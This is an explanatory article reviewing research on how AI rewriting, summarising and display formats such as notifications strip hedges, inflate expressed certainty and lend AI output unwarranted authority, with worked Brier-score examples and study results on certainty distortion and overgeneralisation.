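# How presentation format changes the authority of AI output and hides its uncertainty

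## What does it mean for uncertainty to survive from model to reader?

Large language models (LLMs) power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. People ask them about symptoms, travel, law and the news, but the text people read is often not the model's original answer. A search engine puts a short summary above its results. A phone shows a single line on its lock screen. In some products, one model rewrites another's output before anyone sees it. Here, *compression* means shortening a text into a summary, headline or notification.

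Careful writers show how sure they are largely through *hedges*, words or phrases such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly". Hedges lower a text's *expressed certainty*, which is how sure the text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. They are easy to lose because removing them all can leave a text's names, dates and figures intact. Readers who never see the hedges may believe a claim more firmly than the evidence supports.

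### From the model's confidence to the reader's belief

Take an invented case. A storm has damaged a harbour, and a traveller wants to know when the ferry will run again.

The uncertainty starts in the model. If an LLM is asked ten times which day a ferry leaves, and it answers Monday seven times and Wednesday three times, its confidence in Monday is about 0.7. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, estimate confidence this way, by sampling many answers and calculating the share that do not contradict the claim. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. In both papers, confidence is a statistic and does not imply that the model feels sure. A model may also answer Monday all ten times when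 the ferry leaves on Thursday, an error that better wording cannot fix.

The next stage is the wording of the answer, such as "The ferry will probably resume on Monday." *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes the model's intrinsic uncertainty from its linguistic uncertainty, the doubt that its words convey, and calls an answer faithful when the two agree. To compare them, Eikema and colleagues turn words into numbers using ranges from research on how people interpret them, in which "likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" covers everything above 0.90. If a model with a confidence of 0.7 writes "The ferry resumes on Monday", the uncertainty is lost before anyone shortens the answer.

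A second program then turns the answer into a notification, "Ferry resumes Monday," which keeps the event and the day but drops the hedge. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this *certainty distortion*, a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite meant to keep the meaning. They subtract the certainty of the old text from that of the new, so a positive number means the rewrite sounds more certain than its source. In their opening example, a chest X-ray report gives lung disease as one possible explanation for the image, and a model's paraphrase names the disease as the cause.

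Certainty distortion differs from factual error. The ferry may well run on Monday, which would make the notification true, but the evidence still didn't support its tone. Certainty distortion also differs from *overgeneralisation*, which means stating a finding more broadly than the study supports, for example writing "is effective" for "was effective in this trial". Certainty distortion changes how firmly the text asserts a claim without changing the claim's scope, though a single edit can change both.

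Even a hedge that survives the rewriting can be cut off by the display. A lock screen, where Apple's AI-written news notifications appeared, may have no room for a second line. Displays also add things, such as a logo, a link or a warning. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of addition that look alike. "According to the official notice" is a *verification signifier*, language that suggests backing without showing it. A link to the notice is *material verification support* because the reader can open it and check, though the linked page may still fail to support the claim.

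The last stage is the reader's belief. The traveller sees "Ferry resumes Monday" and is almost sure of it. Steyvers and colleagues use "human confidence" for the probability that a person assigns to the model's answer being right, judging from the language alone. The traveller has only the language to judge from, because the output left out the 0.7.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) offers a useful criterion for whether uncertainty survives from model to reader. It calls a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts, meaning that things they expect with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The criterion is relative to the reader, so the same sentence may serve a harbour pilot well and a tourist badly. Because it tests readers' forecasts, a percentage or a coloured bar could replace "probably", and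 a hedge in the fourth paragraph doesn't help readers who never read it.

### Authority and accuracy

If the notification appeared under the ferry operator's logo, the traveller would probably believe it more, though the logo changes neither the storm damage nor the model's guess. *Authority* here means the belief that a claim gains from its form or its source, and *accuracy* means how often such claims turn out true. Form can affect authority through *processing fluency*, which is how easy a text feels to read and understand. Source affects it through *source credibility*, the belief that a claim gains or loses because of who appears to be making it.

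Philosophers often use "authority" more strictly. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition on which an epistemic authority must really be in a better position to know, and the person deferring must rightly believe so. He contrasts this with accounts that require only the perception. The operator is an authority on its own timetable in the strict sense, while a model's guess under the operator's logo has only perceived authority.

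Perceived authority matters because deference affects how people treat their other reasons. On the "pre-emption" view, an authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Lange rejects that view for AI and argues that its output should normally count as one reason among others. A reader who follows his advice has to know how much weight to give the output, and the hedge is the part of the sentence that indicates this. Lange also worries that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, the signs by which people notice that a human expert has reached the limits of their knowledge. This worry fits the notification exactly but is too strong for a chatbot answer containing "probably". According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), the human-like quality of a chatbot's language seems to encourage people to rely on the text directly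 instead of checking the facts, which may add to the problem.

Trusting an authoritative source can be reasonable. If the operator's notices have been right 99 times out of 100, a reader should believe them more than an anonymous post. A format is a problem when it increases belief without a matching increase in the share of claims that are true. Experiments can isolate the effect of presentation by keeping the claim fixed and varying only how it is presented, so that any change in belief comes from the presentation.

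### Trust, reliance and two ways of being right

Products already try to counter AI's excessive authority by making people trust it less, with short warnings such as "AI can make mistakes". This approach lumps together several things that researchers distinguish.

Trust is an attitude, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on or adopting what an AI says. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews existing definitions and describes reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A traveller can distrust the notification and still drive to the port because they have no other information. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without exercising judgement, but Raees and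 Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance.

Lower trust therefore helps if readers doubt the claims that deserve it, but if they doubt all claims equally, they trade over-reliance for under-reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for health information, treating people's trust in LLMs and their confidence in deciding when to rely on them as different outcomes, which a warning may affect separately. An experiment that reports only a drop in trust doesn't show whether anyone's judgement improved.

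*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a reader is well calibrated, claims they believe at 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the reader's ability to put more confidence in true claims than in false ones. Calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Yona and colleagues describe a system that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging for the same reason. Putting "may" in every sentence can match the overall error rate, but it gives the reader no information about any particular sentence.

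### One hundred claims and three readers

In an invented example, a model makes 100 claims. It marks 40 of them "probably", of which 28 (70%) are true, and the other 60 "certainly", of which 57 (95%) are true. Overall, 85 of the claims are true.

The *Brier score* measures how well a reader's beliefs fit these outcomes. It is the mean squared gap between belief and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for grading rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). His version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) uses the version that is common today, which counts only one of the two gaps and runs from 0 to 1.

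If a share p of some claims is true and a reader believes all of them to degree b, the score works out as

p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = p(1 − p) + (b − p)².

The p(1 − p) part remains for any reader who cannot tell the claims apart. The (b − p)² part is the penalty for holding a belief b that differs from the frequency p. It is zero only when the two are equal, so a reader cannot improve the expected score by stating more or less confidence than the frequencies warrant.

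One reader sees the hedges and believes the "probably" claims at 0.70 and the "certainly" claims at 0.95. Both penalties are zero, and the score is 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.1125. A second reader gets the same claims without the hedges, all in the tone of "certainly", and believes each at 0.95. Since 85% of the claims are true, the score is 0.1275 + 0.10² = 0.1375. A third reader sees no hedges either, but sees a blanket disclaimer that lowers belief in every claim to exactly 0.85. The penalty is again zero, and the score is 0.1275.

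The table adds a reader whose belief a harsher disclaimer has lowered to 0.70. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which Steyvers and colleagues use to measure discrimination. It is the chance that the reader believes a randomly chosen true claim more than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reader | Belief in "probably" claims | Belief in "certainly" claims | Average belief (85% are true) | Brier score | AUC |
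|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the hedges | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.1125 | 0.74 |
| Sees no hedges | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1375 | 0.50 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.1275 | 0.50 |
| Harsh disclaimer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.1500 | 0.50 |

Removing the hedges increases the reader's loss by 0.025, all of it on the 40 "probably" claims. The blanket disclaimer recovers 0.010 of that, or 40%, by matching the reader's average belief to the overall frequency of true claims, which Yates calls calibration-in-the-large. The other 0.015 is lost resolution, the forecasters' term for the credit earned by treating different cases differently, and no uniform warning can restore it. The disclaimer reduces the loss on the "probably" claims from 0.025 to 0.009, but it adds 0.006 on the 60 "certainly" claims, which the reader now doubts more than they deserve.

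Lower trust does not guarantee a better score. The reader who sees the harsh disclaimer trusts the model least and has the worst score of the four. Here, a reader who believes everything at the same level, below 0.75, scores worse than one who believes everything at 0.95.

Suppose a reader gains one unit by acting on a true claim and loses nine by acting on a false one, so acting is worthwhile only if the claim has more than a 0.9 probability of being true. The reader with the hedges acts on the 60 "certainly" claims and nets 57 − 27 = 30. The reader without them acts on all 100 and nets 85 − 135 = −50. The reader with the blanket disclaimer acts on none, nets zero, and misses 85 true claims. If the loss from a false claim is only four units, the threshold drops to 0.8. A reader who sees no hedges then acts on all 100 claims and nets 25, with or without the blanket disclaimer, while the reader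 who sees the hedges nets 45.

The case for keeping hedges assumes that they were informative. If the model had scattered "probably" at random, so that 85% of the claims were true in both groups, a reader who took the words at face value would score 0.1425, worse than a reader who never saw them. Interpreting informative hedges loosely does less harm. With the original hedges, someone who reads "probably" as 0.55 instead of 0.70 still scores 0.1215, better than any reader who saw no hedges. Brier scores must also be compared carefully across studies, because the p(1 − p) part depends on the claims and not on the reader. Yates shows with two imaginary diagnosticians that the less skilled one can get the better raw score because the disease was rarer among their patients.

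How closely real readers and products match this arithmetic is an empirical question. Do models keep hedges when they rewrite and summarise, and when they make mistakes, do they tend to overstate certainty? Do readers who take a claim from a headline correct it after reading the article, and what happens when there is no article? How much more do people believe a claim because of smooth prose, a citation or a familiar name, when these don't make it likelier to be true? When readers see hedges, do they doubt the right claims, or just become more doubtful overall? Which designs help readers tell true claims from false ones as well as lowering average belief?

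## Do hedges survive when AI rewrites or summarises a text?

Language models often change how certain a text sounds, and most of them raise its expressed certainty more often than they lower it. Most changes are slight, and their direction depends on the model, the kind of text and the instruction. The most direct evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who had models restate single sentences and checked whether each new version sounded more certain than the original.

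### Measuring a change in certainty

With c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses (from 0 to 1), x₀ for the original and x₁ for the rewrite, the subtraction described earlier is

δ(x₀, x₁) = c(x₁) − c(x₀).

The *certainty distortion rate* of a set of rewrites is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It splits into an upward part (δ above zero) and a downward part (δ below zero). The rate measures how often certainty changes, not by how much.

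Estimating c is hard because existing classifiers score each sentence on its own and give almost every confident sentence close to full marks. One of them scored a finding containing "suggested" at 0.997 and the same finding with "strongly support" at 0.999, which leaves no room to register an increase. Belem's team therefore estimated δ by direct comparison. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the two texts, labelled only Text A and Text B, and picks one of five verdicts, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. If both verdicts favour the same text, the milder one counts. If they contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie.

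Belem and colleagues first tested this method on sentences that other models had edited to sound less certain, more certain or equally certain. On 100 pairs of each kind, the judge detected 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases, but it also reported a shift in 13 of the "equal" pairs. They then asked 129 people to compare 240 real pairs. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 between a typical annotator and the average of the rest. The judge is therefore about as good as one more annotator, and a shift it reports is best read as a majority impression that many individual readers would miss.

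### Science findings and X-ray reports

The researchers used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers that news outlets had covered, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences because a classifier rated them uncertain. Five models paraphrased the findings and rewrote them as a New York Times journalist would. The same models paraphrased the X-ray sentences and simplified them for patients. The prompts were short and, in this first round, did not mention certainty. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which the judge found a change in certainty, in either direction.

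| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The lowest figures may contain little real change. If the judge raised false alarms on these sentences as often as on the "equal" pairs, it would report a rate of about 12.5% even for a model that never altered certainty. False alarms cannot explain rates near 75%, but only a minority of the changes were clear. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" verdicts, the range for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Among these clear changes, four of the five models still increased certainty more often than they reduced it.

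How much a small shift in wording matters depends on the use. A radiologist may not care whether a report reads "could represent" or "may represent", but will care if the phrase disappears. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, distinguishes rewrites that delete the uncertainty cue, so that a possible diagnosis becomes a definite one, from those that only move towards certainty and those that add hedging.

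Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Gemini, for example, paraphrased the claim that happiness after having a child "may be strongest" the first time as "is strongest". GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the science sentences, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it. Because tentative sentences have more room to become certain and firm ones have more room to become tentative, a sample with too many of either could alone produce such an imbalance. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of the most and least tentative source sentences. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the most tentative sentences and lowered that of only 20–50% of the firmest.

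Human journalists also strip hedges from findings, so the models might just be imitating them. When the same judge compared the original findings with journalists' sentences about them, it found a change in 23.9% of pairs, against 44.3–75.3% for the models. The comparison was not controlled, because the journalists had other material to draw on and their own editorial aims, and did not receive the models' instruction. The sample probably also makes the journalists look more careful than they are. It includes only findings whose news version human raters had scored as a close match, which would have removed some of the loosest journalism, while every model rewrite stayed in. The gap is large enough to suggest that the models do more than reproduce the average habits of science reporters, but its size is uncertain.

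### Larger models, longer texts and repeated rewriting

Most of the five models were small, so the team also ran larger models from three families on the news task. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Model | Certainty changed (%) | Raised (%) | Lowered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
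| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

Larger Claude models changed certainty less often than smaller ones, almost entirely because they made fewer findings sound stronger. The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty as often as the smallest GPT-5.4 model, but it made findings sound weaker twice as often as it made them sound stronger, so the general claim that AI inflates certainty is false for this model on this task. A GPT judge might favour GPT models, but an older classifier unrelated to GPT ranked them in the same order. On X-ray paraphrases, larger models were not consistently better. The rate of changed certainty fell from 24.3% to 18.6% between the two Gemini models but barely moved between the smallest and largest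 Claude models (29.1% to 27.4%), and the full GPT-5.4 changed certainty more often than GPT-5.4 mini (19.0% against 11.1%).

The experiments ran from March to May 2026, so they do not cover models released since. The other experiments described below are older. Extrapolating to newer models is risky, because the trend with size differs between these three families, and in a study of earlier models, the newer ones did worse on a related measure.

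Rates were lower for whole documents. In paraphrases and one-sentence summaries of 500 academic abstracts, 15–25% of matched claims changed in certainty, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases for every decrease. In full X-ray reports, only 2–5% of sentences changed in certainty. Belem and colleagues treat these numbers as provisional because they did not check this version of the judge against human readers. The method also fails to count cases where a summary drops a whole caveat, such as a sentence warning about a small sample, because it compares only claims that appear in both texts.

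Products often pass text through more than one model, so the team had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Science sentences changed mostly on the first pass, but X-ray sentences kept changing. After one pass, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain than the original, and after five passes 40%, while the share that had become less certain stayed roughly flat. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks like a fair paraphrase of the one before. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many uncertainty words per 100 words as the science sentences, so repeated paraphrasing had more of them to remove, but the researchers did not test whether this explains the difference.

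### Broader claims in science summaries

Summaries can also overgeneralise by dropping the limits on a claim, even when they keep its hedge. The main study of this problem is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

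Two experts coded whether each text contained a "generalised" conclusion. A conclusion counted if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category (a *generic*, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of the texts and agreed well with the first two. If more summaries than originals contained such conclusions, the surplus counted as overgeneralisation. The table shows the percentage of texts with a generalised conclusion for 100 medical abstracts and their summaries. The plain prompt asked only for a summary, and the accuracy prompt added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

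| Text | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Newer models broadened conclusions more than older ones in most families, and the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in the table that improved. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, and they recommend Claude for this work. The recommendation is weaker than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced generalised conclusions for 40 of the 100 abstracts, twice the original number, and the sample was so small that even this doubling just missed statistical significance.

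The human-written summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise medical articles for doctors. They were not detectably more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. Summaries of the same 100 articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing such conclusions as the human-written ones. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 25% of the human-written summaries contained generalised conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 62% of the AI summaries did, which is about two and a half times as likely.

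### Is broader wording just simplification?

Much of what the coders counted as overgeneralisation looks harmless. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats, and the summary said it "does not significantly increase" them. Most people would call this shift to the present tense normal English. Readers want to know what a result means now, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can be justified and useful. They did not assess whether the evidence supported the broader claims. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but urges caution about its conclusions, and he begins his critique with its narrow, technical definition of overgeneralisation.

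The objection is valid for the largest numbers. The study's range of 26–73% for the worst models measures how often they added broader wording, and some unknown part of that wording was warranted. In its own publicity, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University misses this distinction and reports that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, which is a broader and firmer claim than the paper makes.

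Simplification does not explain everything. *Journal Watch* summaries also simplify, but they showed no detectable rise in generalised conclusions. Short summaries can therefore keep their limits, although *Journal Watch* is written for doctors, and summaries for the public might broaden more. Other examples go well beyond a change of tense. One trial found that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and turned a result on one measure into a general endorsement.

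Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople judged generic claims more generalisable and more credible than most scientists did, and that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist who approves a simplified sentence in a summary may therefore be approving a weaker claim than the one the public takes from it. The finding also suggests that ordinary readers often do not supply the missing limits for themselves, as a defence of simplification would require.

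### One hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) took repeated rewriting much further, passing texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call saw only the previous output and was instructed to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A final call then addressed the text to a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times. Because the instruction asked the model to select, some loss was expected, and the experiment shows what the model treats as important.

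In the first study, the source was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, with 26 marked items of information. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 items remained, in about 50 words. Most of the loss came within the first 20 steps, and the text was nearly stable after that. The city's name always survived and the budget usually did, while vote counts and dates survived in about a third of the chains. Percentages, quotations, opinions and hedges disappeared first, and the typical hedge was gone after one step. Asking for a version for humans at the end did not restore any of the lost items.

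Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that tentative claims reach the end of the chain as unqualified ones. The evidence for this is thin, because the story contained only two marked hedges. One was a councillor's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", and the other, "acknowledged concerns", is hardly a hedge. Opinions disappeared as fast as hedges did, so the usual outcome was probably that the whole warning was lost while the $4.7 million budget figure stayed. The reader then sees the figure with no sign that anyone doubts it. A comparison of matched claims misses this loss, because no remaining sentence sounds firmer than its source.

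In the second study, ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners and weight, in tones ranging from "remains speculative" to "mathematical fact". They began between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all were within 0.6 points of each other, at around 4.4. Hedged texts had become firmer and assertive ones softer. The assertive texts moved further, which the researchers interpret as a norm against overclaiming. But any convergence on 4.4 would produce this difference, because the most assertive text started 2.8 points away and the most hedged one 2.0.

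For each type of content, the researchers then gave about 200 online participants either the original text or the end product of a chain. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, and readers of the relayed version 42%. Almost nobody in the second group could state the number of new jobs or the name of the councillor who voted against the plan, because the text no longer contained them. This group rated the story less sufficient as information (2.86 on a 7-point scale, against 3.49), but supported the project about as much as the first group did.

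Both the hedged and the assertive sweetener texts clearly gained authority from the relay, as these average ratings on 7-point scales show.

| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

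AI processing may have won the hedged text undeserved trust, since the text lost its caution and gained credibility while the evidence stayed the same. With the assertive text, readers may instead have been responding sensibly to the removal of bluster. Ghafouri and Ferrara write that the relay polishes assertive text further, which seems to conflict with their own finding that it makes such text less assertive. Neither result shows whether readers' beliefs about sweeteners became more accurate, and the relayed texts did not make people more willing to use sweeteners.

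Relaying also removed disagreement. The final versions of a text that set out three views on data privacy kept, on average, fewer than one of them, and only 59% still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs. Readers noticed this too, and rated the relayed text less fair to multiple perspectives (4.85 against 5.90). Relaying a text about inviting a controversial speaker to a university didn't change readers' opinions for or against the invitation, but it made them less confident in those opinions. Shortened text can therefore lower readers' confidence as well as raise it, at least on a question where they expect to hear both sides.

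### Does convergence contradict inflation?

These results can be partly reconciled with those of Belem and colleagues, although one study finds a pull towards moderate confidence and the other a bias towards more confidence. In both studies, hedged texts tend to become more confident and assertive ones less so. If a model has a preferred tone and most of the texts it receives are more cautious, a pull towards that tone will raise confidence overall. Science sentences in the Belem experiment also levelled off in confidence after the first rewrite, as one would expect if they had reached a stable tone.

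Belem's team found more upward than downward movement even between equally large groups of tentative and firm sentences, and their X-ray sentences kept becoming firmer over five passes. That pattern does not fit well with a single resting point for all texts. The resting point more likely varies with the kind of writing, and is higher for a news report or a radiology finding than for a message from one AI agent to another. The measures also differ, since Ghafouri and Ferrara averaged the size of each change while Belem's team counted changes of any size. Because the relay used one model and one instruction, nobody yet knows whether 4.4 applies to language models in general or just to Gemini 3.0 Flash.

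Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health, 64 of which they had labelled fake and 10 real. Summaries by a language model contained a smaller proportion of both certain and tentative words than the full transcripts. Conversational hedges, the equivalents of "maybe" and "I feel that", dropped sharply, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" became slightly more common. Institutional and technical vocabulary took up a larger share of the text, and the summaries sounded less like someone talking and more like an expert explaining.

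A second language model then judged whether each video was real or fake. It was more likely to call both fake and real videos real when given summaries instead of full transcripts. With transcripts, it mistook 1 of the 64 fake videos for real and 6 of the 10 real videos for fake. With summaries, it mistook 32 fake videos for real and 2 real videos for fake. The average of its accuracy on fake videos and its accuracy on real ones was 69% with transcripts and 65% with summaries, so the result does not show that summaries made it much worse at telling the two apart. The test used only ten real videos, one person's labels and a model in place of a human reader, so it gives only a hint about how summaries affect authority.

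Convergence harms human readers even when the average tone is about right. If AI rewrites a cautious source and a confident one in the same measured prose, the reader can't tell which was more certain, and is no better off than the reader given a blanket disclaimer in the earlier example of 100 claims.

### Why models drop hedges

Summaries lose hedges partly because hedges take up words, but models can also strengthen a claim without shortening it, for example by replacing "suggests" with "shows". Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to raise certainty, but the news instruction still had an effect after they controlled for length. Among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models raised certainty in about 45–55% of cases.

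A second possible explanation is that models follow the habits of each genre. They learn from human writing, in which science journalism tends to be confident and radiology reports have standard phrases for doubt. A request for a news story may therefore produce a confident style regardless of the source. This fits the higher rates for news rewriting and the lower rates for X-ray reports. It also fits the models' wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often used phrases such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find" and the original verb. However, genre cannot be the full explanation, because plain paraphrasing, which does not call for a journalistic style, changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of science sentences.

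A model might also write more firmly about claims that it "believes", meaning those that its other answers support. To test this on the science sentences, the team asked each model whether it supported each claim and how certain it was, then compared the answers with the changes the model had made. The correlation was close to zero, at about −0.1. This is the most direct evidence against any of the proposed causes, although the test covered only one kind of text.

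Researchers most often point to training on human preferences as the explanation, though they have tested it the least. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which models favoured emphatic certainty only after this stage, and human raters marked down expressions of doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, also cites evidence that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over hedging. Peters and Chin-Yee favour this explanation too. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, only a research preview when they tested it, broadened claims less than most of the finished models. One model is weak support, and they also mention another explanation,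 that later training overwrites skills learned earlier.

Answering a question is a different task from restating someone else's sentence, so findings about answering may not apply to restating. The relay experiment also poses a problem for the simple version of the theory, since a model trained only to sound decisive should have kept "mathematical fact", but Gemini toned it down. Training towards a calm, professional manner would fit this result better, because that manner is firmer than a very hedged text and milder than a boastful one. The decisive test would be to give one model the same rewriting task before and after its preference training, which none of these studies did.

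### Asking a model to keep the hedges

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original's level of certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their science prompts, one at a time: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, so the bias towards greater certainty remained until the third instruction removed most of it.

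About 40% of rewrites still changed the text's certainty, but now roughly as many lowered it as raised it. Someone who read hundreds of rewrites would get about the right impression on average, but someone who read only one, about their own illness for example, couldn't tell whether the model had raised, lowered or kept the original certainty. The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these changes, though its record on "equal" pairs suggests that most are real.

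Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that their accuracy prompt backfired in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, though they did not test this explanation. Belem's broad instructions to preserve meaning and avoid invention did not backfire. The two studies used different models a year apart, and one measured the scope of claims while the other measured their certainty, so neither result refutes the other. Because a general request to be accurate has an unpredictable effect, it seems reasonable for users to name what they want kept, such as the hedges, the study population or the past tense.

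The findings on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, conflict more directly. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries at the lowest setting had 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion than those at 0.7, and they recommend the lowest setting for high-stakes work. In the Belem experiment, the lowest setting made distortion worse by 9–20%, mostly by adding certainty. A user who follows the recommendation might get narrower claims that sound too certain.

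Belem and colleagues suggest two approaches beyond prompting, but tested neither. A system could compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that change the certainty, or developers could train models on example rewrites that preserve it. The first approach would be limited by the weaknesses of whatever judge compared the texts, and it would need an extra check for caveats that the rewrite left out completely.

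## What do headlines do to readers' beliefs?

Editors were turning cautious findings into short, confident headlines long before language models did. Psychologists have tested how readers interpret these headlines, and media researchers have traced where the caution is lost. Nearly all of this research concerns headlines that people wrote, but it is relevant to any short text that appears above a longer, more careful one.

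A headline is meant to summarise an article and attract people to it. *When News Headlines Go Wrong* (Rony, 2025), a dissertation on misleading headlines, argues that these aims conflict because a faithful summary needs qualifications, which lack of space and competition for clicks push out. Journalists whom Rony interviewed blamed search rankings, social media metrics and paywalls. His main example is "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer". The article explained that the danger came from the temperature and applied to any very hot drink. Every word of the headline is defensible, but it could lead a reader to switch to equally hot coffee.

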